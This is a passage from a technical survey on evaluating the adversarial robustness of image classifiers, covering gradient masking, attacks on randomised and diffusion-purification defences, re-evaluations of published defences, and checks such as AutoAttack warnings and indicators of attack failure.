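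In practice, an attack with five surrogates is closer to an ensemble of attacks than to five random restarts of one attack. The loss and search procedure stay the same, but the surrogates can fail on different inputs, while restarts often fail on the same ones.

Other recent work looks for a better replacement gradient. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a surrogate gradient that adapts to each neuron's accumulated input, for attackers who don't know which surrogate the network used. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies networks whose parts are trained separately, sometimes with random feedback. The gradients from that training were ineffective for attacks, so the study takes gradients from a substitute model and uses them in standard methods such as PGD.

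It can be hard to tell whether a spiking network is robust or merely difficult to attack. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that an undefended spiking architecture, SEW-ResNet, performed about as well under attack as several leading defences. A similar architecture, Spiking-ResNet, did not. The study attributes the difference to sparse gradients, which are zero for most pixel values, and cites a theoretical link between sparse gradients and lower vulnerability. But sparse gradients also give the attack less information, so a failed attack could explain the same result.

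*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises the same question. Its training method keeps neurons away from their thresholds, produces sparser gradients, and improves accuracy against several gradient attacks, including APGD. The undefended network in that study had 5.92% accuracy after a single gradient step, so spiking neurons don't always hide adversarial examples.

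AutoAttack is a weaker reference for networks attacked through surrogate gradients than for ordinary ones, because three of its four attacks depend on the surrogate. With a poor surrogate, APGD-T and AutoAttack could give similar robust accuracies that are both far too high. A large gap between them is a clearer sign of gradient masking, such as the 11 points that Square Attack added on Melis and colleagues' sparse k-winners-take-all ResNet.

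Quantized networks store weights and activations as low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy quantization can make a model look resistant to simple gradient attacks. An attacker can often avoid this problem by computing gradients on the full-precision version of the network, which behaves similarly.

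But quantization doesn't always mask gradients. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify brain-wave recordings. If rounding had hidden the gradients, attacks made on the full-precision network and transferred to the quantized ones should have worked better than direct attacks. Instead, the two were almost equally strong, with direct attacks leaving 22.57% and 22.52% accuracy on two quantized versions and transferred attacks leaving 22.78% and 22.70%.

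The study simulated the quantization for these attacks. Simulations often include a replacement gradient for the rounding step, which may be why direct attacks worked. On real hardware, the quantized network had similar accuracy under PGD, 27.78% compared with 27.58% in simulation. For 8-bit networks like these, a gradient attack on the simulated or full-precision version seems to be enough to expose the weakness. That may not hold for image classifiers or for coarser rounding, where the full-precision network matches the quantized one less closely.

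## Defences on which AutoAttack itself is unreliable

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, attacks that beat AutoAttack under the l-infinity norm usually beat it by less than a percentage point. On defences that add randomness or clean the image before classifying it, an attack fitted to the defence can beat AutoAttack by much more, up to 51 percentage points in the results below. Even if a standard single attack and AutoAttack give similar results on such a defence, both may greatly overestimate its robustness.

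### Averaging gradients over random draws

A randomised defence makes random choices each time it classifies a picture, for example about what noise to add. Write f(x, r) for its output on picture x with random draw r. The gradient for one draw shows how to fool the network on that draw, but the next draw will be different. The attacker therefore tries to raise the average loss over all draws. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) estimates the gradient of that average from K draws:

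$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x,r),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(f(x,r_k),y)$$

Averaging K draws reduces the error in the gradient estimate by a factor of the square root of K. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then has the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 draws 81%, and an average of 100 draws 98%. An l-infinity attack uses only the sign, so with one draw per step it would move this pixel value the wrong way in 42% of its steps. Taking more steps can partly make up for using few draws, because errors in different steps tend to cancel.

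AutoAttack's "rand" version averages 20 draws at each of its 100 steps. Croce and Hein used this kind of averaging in 2020 to test nine combinations of randomised network and perturbation limit, and APGD-CE was the strongest single attack on all nine. The table gives four of the results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR, untargeted | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
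| Wang and colleagues | 48.81 | 49.37 | 45.56 | 51.48 |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 30.1 | 31.9 | 26.3 | 52.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 21.5 | 24.3 | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| JEM-10 (Grathwohl and colleagues) | 11.69 | 15.88 | 9.92 | 47.6 |

Across the nine tests, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 5.4 points lower under APGD-CE than under the DLR attack. But six of the tests involve versions of JEM, for which Croce and Hein attacked the least random version without averaging and reused the resulting images on the others. Only the tests in the first three rows used averaged gradients, and in those APGD-CE's advantage was 0.6 to 2.8 points. The DLR attack was also untargeted, so the results don't show that APGD-CE would beat APGD-T on a randomised network.

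Although APGD-CE was the best single attack, it overstated robustness by more than three points on each of the first three rows, compared with the whole ensemble. The current "rand" version is a weaker reference than that ensemble because it contains only the two untargeted APGD attacks. Its 20 draws may also be too few for a very noisy defence.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) uses one to filter a classifier's inputs. It adds random noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's change so that the model removes both.

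Each noising step shrinks the picture slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise ε_t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a standard schedule in which β, the variance of the noise added at each step, rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After the first 100 steps, the noise has a variance of about 0.10, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the usual attack limit of 8/255 becomes about 0.06, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Using fewer steps leaves more of the attacker's change in the picture, but adding more steps starts to destroy the picture's content and eventually lowers both ordinary and robust accuracy.

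The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That would put it above every adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison, the best of which reached 66.56%.

The difficulty is in computing the gradient. Each denoising step runs a large network, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes, while the defence may use 100 or more. Evaluators have tried several ways around this:

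- BPDA skips the problem by treating the whole filter as if it left the picture unchanged on the backward pass.
- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to get the gradient. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can spoil the result.
- Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Backpropagation then fits in memory and gives the exact gradient of a slightly different filter.
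- Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when it needs them. The gradient is exact, but the attack takes longer.

Lee and Kim compared most of these on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. ADP and GDMP are other purification defences built on the same idea.

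| Defence | BPDA | PGD, adjoint | PGD, surrogate or full gradient | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 74.38 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| ADP | 66.91 | – | 33.48 | 59.53 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | – | 24.06 | – |

DiffPure's robust accuracy fell by 27.5 points when only the method of computing PGD's gradient was changed. PGD also reduced robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by 16.8 points on DiffPure and 26.1 on ADP. Under l2, PGD was still the stronger attack, but by smaller margins of 2.3 points on DiffPure and 6.3 on ADP.

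It is less clear why PGD does so much better, but one plausible reason is APGD's step-size rule. On a randomised network the loss varies by chance, so APGD may halve its steps too early and return to a point where the loss was high only by chance. PGD's fixed steps avoid both problems.

AutoAttack also gets the ranking wrong here. Lee and Kim's own purification defence uses eight rounds of noising and denoising. Under AutoAttack it has 70.47% robust accuracy, compared with 63.38% for the best adversarially trained network with the same classifier architecture. Under PGD with averaging, the purification defence falls to 55.82%. The adversarially trained network has 66.01% under PGD, so its lower figure is still the one from AutoAttack. If we take the lower figure for each defence, the adversarially trained network is ahead by more than seven points.

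Weak gradients also made it hard to tell which parts of a defence worked. The DiffPure paper had reported, using the adjoint method, that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. With better gradients, Lee and Kim found the opposite. The robust accuracy of one such classifier fell from 69.03% to 52.97% when purification with 200 noising steps was added. GDMP steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the original input. One version of this steering changed robust accuracy by only about one percentage point under BPDA, but lowered it from 38.44% to 6.88% under PGD with averaging.

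Making the surrogate gradient match the defence more closely doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. With 200 noising steps, using more denoising steps in the attack sometimes made it weaker, even though it then resembled the real defence more closely. Against a defence that purified each picture five times, modelling three rounds worked better than modelling all five. An evaluator therefore has to try several approximations and keep the result that is worst for the defence.

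Later work has mostly confirmed the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) uses PGD with many random draws and full gradients computed through checkpointing, and reports 41% to 46% robust accuracy for DiffPure with different samplers and numbers of denoising steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also treats the original result as an overestimate. However, a 2026 paper on a new randomised defence, discussed below, still uses purification's AutoAttack figures as its baseline.

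### Defences that adapt at test time

Purification is one of the adaptive test-time defences, which do extra computation on each input before or while classifying it. According to Lee and Kim, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studies this class and stresses the search for worst-case changes. Randomness and repeated network calls make that search hard because both can obfuscate the gradient. Lee and Kim's advice generally follows that study but is more specific about diffusion models.

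They tested two defences of this class that use no diffusion model. SODEF passes the picture's internal features through a differential equation that should pull them towards a stable point, where a small change to the picture no longer matters. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on it twice:

| Network and gradient | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Classifier without SODEF | 53.69 |
| With SODEF, adjoint gradient | 57.76 |
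| With SODEF, direct backpropagation | 49.28 |

SODEF appears to either raise or lower accuracy under AutoAttack by four points, depending on how the software differentiates the differential equation. Accuracy under AutoAttack therefore isn't a single well-defined quantity for a defence like this one. A single attack could match AutoAttack's 57.76% merely because both used the adjoint gradient.

DISCO, the other defence, uses a network to predict the clean colour of each pixel from its surroundings. It kept 47.18% accuracy under BPDA but 0% under the stronger of PGD and AutoAttack with direct gradients. The filter is differentiable, so BPDA lost useful information by leaving it out of the gradient calculation. BPDA can therefore badly overstate robustness when a real gradient is available.

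### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. The leading RobustBench entries at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, the claimed accuracies rose to about 78% and 51%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence makes four copies of each picture, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes to each, and feeds all four to the network at once. It takes predictions from many of the network's layers, not just the last. They had found that when a picture is altered to make the last layer misclassify it, predictions from most earlier layers still match its true class.

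A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers. The final score for a class is the median over layers or, when the layers differ in quality, the third-highest value. Suppose three layers give a picture of a cat these scores, and the third layer has been fooled:

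| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| Combined | 3.3 (mean) | 5 (mean) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) |

The mean gives "dog" because of one very confident layer, while CrossMax still gives "cat". But CrossMax also makes an attacker's progress harder to detect. If a small change to the picture raises layer 1's dog score from 3 to 3.9, the mean rises, but the median stays at −1 because layer 2 still determines it. The median's gradient for that change is therefore zero.

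Fort and Lakshminarayanan took some care over the evaluation. During development they used APGD-CE and APGD-T, usually on 128 images, because these two attacks caused most of the loss of accuracy. They then ran all four attacks. At the very end, without further tuning, they ran the "rand" version, which gave the published figures. This is close to the shortened procedure that works well on adversarially trained networks. As evidence against gradient masking, they reported that when the attack started from a blank picture with no limit on the changes, it drew recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

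Their results table gives reason for doubt, though, because the published accuracies are higher than those the two attacks reached. The network with a published accuracy of 72% had fallen to 68.75% by the end of the attacks, and a smaller CIFAR-10 network with a published accuracy of 64.06% had fallen to 44.53%. An ensemble of attacks can't normally do worse than its strongest member. The published figures probably come from feeding the altered pictures back into the network with new random draws, which restored some correct answers. If so, the attacks had often found pictures that fooled the network on one draw but not reliably.

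Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with the official code and attacked it again. Their version is smaller than the one behind the 72% claim, so its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is lower. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images. The second, third and fourth PGD rows each add something to the attack in the row above.

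| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| the same, with gradients averaged over draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| the same, with more steps and draws and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Adapted APGD with cross-entropy | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Worst case over adapted PGD and APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

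Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps helped average out the noise. On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement came from searching for adversarial examples on an easier copy of the defence, with CrossMax replaced by a simple mean, and then trying them on the real defence. The final PGD attack used up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step, for up to 40,000 gradients per image, ten times as many as AutoAttack's "rand" version.

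With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but that can't explain a fall of 51 points. Adding the adapted APGD attack to the adapted PGD attack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, so on this defence one well-adapted attack gave nearly the same result as two together. Both results were far from AutoAttack's.

Zhang and colleagues also found that known tests would have exposed the problem. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they fixed the random draws. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found those examples only 60% of the time. The recognisable features in the perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, because robust networks often have interpretable gradients but so do some that aren't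 robust.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because its attack had a serious bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the bug to how the attack chained several rounds of PGD. Each round allowed changes of up to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. After four rounds, the change had reached about 30/255, and with the default 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and they now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program. The table above comes from their corrected version.

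Fort's own attack, kept within the limit, left his network with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because his network was stronger than the one in the re-evaluation. He also questions the threat model. At a lecture, he showed two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of classes, and the audience mostly agreed with the network's "wrong" answers, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. If the change alters what people see, it's hard to call the network's answer an error. However, two hand-picked pictures are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

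### Adaptive attacks and the case for a standard test

Tramèr and colleagues made the general argument for adaptive attacks in 2020. They studied 13 defences whose original evaluations were meant to be adaptive, and found all 13 weaker than claimed. The successful attacks started from a standard method such as PGD and changed whatever the defence interfered with, for example the loss, the number of steps or a component of the network. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, count nine different loss functions among these attacks. A fixed test uses losses chosen in advance and can't remove a component that its designers didn't anticipate.

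The main objection to handmade attacks is that they are hard to standardise. They take an expert's time, and the result depends on what that expert thinks to try. Robustness figures aren't comparable if a specialist attacked one defence for a week and a student attacked another for an afternoon. AutoAttack's fixed settings avoid this problem. The bug in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* also shows that a custom attack can overstate a defence's weakness, which widely used code is less likely to do.

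The objection is stronger for rankings than for individual claims. A leaderboard must test every entry in the same way, which is one reason RobustBench has entry rules. But anyone can check an adversarial example, whatever attack produced it, by confirming that the change stays within the limit and that the network gives the wrong answer, repeatedly if it is randomised. Standardisation therefore matters much less for showing that a robustness figure is too high than for showing that it is about right.

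Zhang and colleagues add that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas. They describe it as applying known techniques until one works, which suggests that software could do part of the job.

### An automated search

In 2021 Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that searches for an attack to fit each defence. Xie and colleagues compared the Probability Margin Attack with a different method that is also called Adaptive AutoAttack.

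The tool searches in two stages. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing some layers and replacing the backward pass of others with a smooth approximation, and judges each version by how well APGD-CE attacks it. The final check always uses the original network. The tool then builds an ensemble for that defence, made up of three attacks run in sequence. To choose each attack, it tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. The search for the next attack uses only the images that the earlier ones failed on.

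The comparison covered 24 defences on CIFAR-10. To strengthen AutoAttack, Yao and colleagues added BPDA for defences with non-differentiable steps and used the "rand" version for randomised ones. The table gives a selection.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Five adversarially trained RobustBench networks | 57.14 to 62.80 | 57.16 to 62.79 |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues), limit 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
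| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Detector of adversarial inputs (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| the same detector, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64 | 26.87 |
| Adversarially trained k-winners-take-all, limit 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| the same network, with a larger time limit | 64.91 | 17.70 |

On the five RobustBench networks, the search through many alternative attacks changed robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points, and every attack it chose was a variant of APGD. This supports using APGD-T or AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On ten of the other defences, however, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did.

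The last two rows show that a failed search can be misleading. With the usual time limit, the search lowered the figure for the k-winners-take-all network by only 1.35 points, which seems to confirm AutoAttack's result. With a longer limit, the search lowered the figure by 47 points. The second attack took 38 hours to run, compared with under three for AutoAttack.

Attacks designed by experts were sometimes weaker than those the search found and sometimes stronger. On the detector by Stutz and colleagues, the best handmade combination left 31.6% accuracy, more than the eight-attack sequence did. On k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues' attack had left 0.16% accuracy. When Yao and colleagues removed the method behind that attack from the search, the tool found a substitute that left 2.31%. They acknowledge that the search can only combine techniques that someone has already put into it.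 The attacks it found for the five RobustBench networks ran faster than AutoAttack, but took longer on all five when search time was included.

### A 2026 defence that relies on AutoAttack

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). Its network consists of small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment, so that a local disturbance should die out instead of spreading. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. The vectors start in random positions, which makes the network a randomised defence.

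OPL classifies 86.81% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and has 76.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack's "rand" version with 20 draws, at a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-100 the figure is 50.44%. If these figures were close to the truth, OPL would be more robust than the best adversarially trained networks, at a small fraction of their training cost. Habibi and colleagues ran several further attacks to look for gradient masking:

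| Attack on CIFAR-10 | OPL | Same network without predictive pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, "rand" version | 76.63 | 64.98 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 | – |
| Square Attack | 81.81 | – |
| PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59 | 67.05 |

PGD becomes stronger with more steps, which Habibi and colleagues take as a sign of informative gradients. This improvement rules out gradients that are zero or pure noise, but the gradients could still be only partly useful, since PGD on *Ensemble everything everywhere* also made some progress before Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack. Habibi and colleagues' PGD runs averaged only five draws per step, yet the 100-step version did slightly better than AutoAttack.

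Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack on OPL, which Habibi and colleagues say is expected when gradients are informative. This result gives little reassurance on a randomised defence, although the reverse would have been a clear warning. Lee and Kim's purification method kept 89.38% accuracy under Square Attack and 70.47% under AutoAttack, but PGD with averaging lowered its accuracy to 55.82%. Random noise can obscure whether a change has helped, so Square Attack can fail along with the gradient attacks.

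In the last row, the attacker made the pictures on an ordinary, undefended network, without using OPL's gradients or outputs. Attacks of this kind are usually much weaker than white-box ones, but this one lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, while AutoAttack lowered it by 10.2. The pictures were all within the same limit as AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples. This is a typical symptom of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues say that AutoAttack's result isn't the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks might lower it, but their abstract still gives 76.63%. Their results support a figure of at most 70.59%.

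The same row casts doubt on how much the pretraining helps. It adds 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.5 against the transferred pictures. AutoAttack is the stronger attack without pretraining, as it should be, but the weaker one with it. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from making the network harder to attack through its gradients.

The comparison with other defences has a similar weakness. Habibi and colleagues claim a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence, DiffPure at 71.29%, and list Lee and Kim's method at 70.47%. Both are AutoAttack figures, so the comparison is consistent, but Lee and Kim recommended against using AutoAttack on purification defences because it greatly overstated their robustness. The lead shows that OPL resists AutoAttack better than two defences on which AutoAttack is known to be unreliable.

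OPL may still have some robustness. The transferred pictures left 70.59% accuracy, and the true figure may not be far below that. But the "rand" version of AutoAttack contains no targeted attack, and nobody appears to have attacked OPL through a simplified copy, the step that helped most against *Ensemble everything everywhere* on CIFAR-10. A single attack that matched AutoAttack's 76.63% would not confirm that figure, because the cruder attack with transferred pictures has already shown it to be at least six points too high.

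## How to check whether one attack is enough for a given model

High robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, so an evaluator needs other evidence before relying on a single attack. Several tests can show that an attack is failing on a given model. Passing them is weaker evidence that the attack works, because each test misses some kinds of failure.

### Basic checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes results that any working attack should produce. One check is to allow very large changes. At an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey. A network without randomness gives that grey picture one answer, which is right for at most a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With no limit, the attacker can replace a cat with a truck, and robust accuracy should fall to zero. A higher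 figure in either case means the attack isn't working properly.

Doubling the number of steps also shouldn't make the model misclassify many more images. With perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, while AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000.

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so a gradient attack should break nearly every image that a gradient-free attack breaks. The evaluator has to compare the two image by image, because a gradient attack can give the lower robust accuracy overall yet miss images that the other attack breaks. A cruder version of the same check is to try a few hundred thousand random changes. If any of them produce adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, that attack needs to be improved.

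All three checks can miss serious failures. An attack with a zero gradient passes the doubling test because extra steps change nothing. Ma and colleagues' four defences with imbalanced gradients passed the usual tests for gradient masking, although PGD with cross-entropy greatly overstated their robustness. The black-box comparison can also fail because, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles of networks that mask gradients. One such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, including Square Attack, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

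A sound defence can also fail a check. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than APGD-T, yet the network's robust accuracy is still 88.50% under AutoAttack. The failed check shows that APGD-T's estimate is about two points too high, not that the defence is worthless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its own list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and notes that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item.

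### AutoAttack's automatic warnings

Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack's code in September 2021. The software still runs the attacks, but it prints a warning when it finds one of these conditions:

| Condition | What the software looks for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | different outputs for the same images | the standard version doesn't average over random draws |
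| Zero gradients | images on which the gradient is exactly zero | a gradient attack has no direction to follow |
| Softmax outputs | outputs between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 | the attacks need logits, not probabilities |
| Optimization at test time | gradient computations while the model classifies a picture | gradients through the loop are costly or unreliable |
| Gain from Square Attack | a drop of more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result | the gradients may be misleading |

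Ignoring the softmax warning can ruin an evaluation. Logits of 500, 300, 100 and 0 turn into probabilities that the computer stores as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Any loss computed from those probabilities has a zero gradient, even the difference-of-logits ratio, which is meant to handle extreme logits. Giving the attack the logits instead of the probabilities fixes the problem.

The Square Attack warning came from Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network, whose published robust accuracy was 52.4%. When *RobustBench* described the warning in 2021, that network was the only one flagged in more than 120 evaluations. The threshold of 0.2 percentage points is 20 images in 10,000 or two in 1,000, so a few chance successes can trigger the warning on a small test set.

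Someone who runs only APGD-T to save time never gets this warning, because it requires Square Attack, the slowest part of the ensemble. Running Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive APGD-T provides much of the same benefit. The other warnings take almost no extra compute, but they catch only obvious problems. For example, a gradient can be nonzero on every image and still point the wrong way. The software also checks for randomness, softmax outputs and test-time optimization only on the first batch of images.

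### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, object that finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and slower, so a gain from Square Attack can't reliably reveal every bad evaluation. They instead examine the gradient attack while it runs, using six indicators:

| Indicator | Triggers when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
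| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the image | average over random points |
| Silent success | the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a picture that isn't one | keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimization | the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or larger steps |
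| Transfer failure | the picture fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | attack a closer copy |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | a different loss |

For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and computes

$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\,1\Big)$$

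where L₀ is the loss at the image and each Lᵢ is the loss at one of the random points. The indicator triggers when V is at least 0.1.

The check for incomplete optimization uses the best loss found so far, which is the lowest one because the attack minimizes the loss in Pintor and colleagues' notation. Suppose the best loss falls from 2.00 to 0.50 over the whole run, and from 0.53 to 0.50 in the last ten steps. Those ten steps account for 0.03/1.50, or 2%, of the improvement, so the attack should run for longer.

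The evaluator first checks ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either problem would make the full attack pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If the evaluator finds none of these problems but the attack still fails, the next step is to try an unconstrained attack on ten images.

Silent success is a programming error in which an attack finds an adversarial example and then discards it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. On k-winners-take-all, it affected the original attack on 23% of the images. Similarly, when AutoAttack fails, it returns the starting image instead of the altered one, which an evaluator may want to try on another model.

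Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations they knew to be weak. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, measured on 100 images per defence. "Corrected" refers to the attack after they fixed the problems.

| Defence | Original | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
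| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Every original evaluation triggered at least two indicators. Evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both using 100 steps of PGD, triggered none.

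The two APGD columns are more relevant to choosing a single attack. Cross-entropy fails on defensive distillation, which produces extreme logits, while the DLR loss works. On the two defences that reject suspicious inputs, cross-entropy does better than DLR. Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal scores to every class when an input looks unfamiliar, so the denominator of DLR becomes tiny and the loss stops being useful. An evaluator who always preferred DLR would also have made a large error on Yu and colleagues' detector. The indicators would have helped in all these cases, since at least one was triggered whenever the APGD figure was more than five points above the corrected one.

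The indicators seem too sensitive on stronger models. Pintor and colleagues ran both APGD attacks on six more defences, including five from RobustBench, and an unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images for each. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with later work on the RobustBench entries. Carmon and colleagues' network triggered the indicator on three or four of ten images, yet many other attacks on leading adversarially trained networks have found robust accuracy only slightly below AutoAttack's figures. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255 of it.

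The sixth defence, by Stutz and colleagues, triggered the indicator on all ten images and had 90% accuracy under both attacks. The warning was probably justified, since Yao and colleagues' automated search reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same defence to 26.87%. But the number of failures doesn't reliably distinguish good evaluations from bad ones, as the weak original attack on k-winners-take-all also failed on only four images.

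### Planting adversarial examples

A more demanding test gives the attack something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the model so that every tested image has a known adversarial example within the limit, and then run the attack on it. For an image x, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points around x, some well inside the permitted set and others exactly at distance ε.
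2. Pass x and all these points through every layer of the model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs that separates x and the inner points from the outer ones. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example for x, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer's weights to match the range of the original logits. Without that step, the test could remove the extreme logits that had made the attack fail.

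The result means little if the planted examples are easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also sample random points, about as many as the attack takes steps. More inner points make the test harder, as does moving the decision boundary closer to the outer points. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack passes if it then does much better than random sampling. It fails if it doesn't get close to a perfect score on any version.

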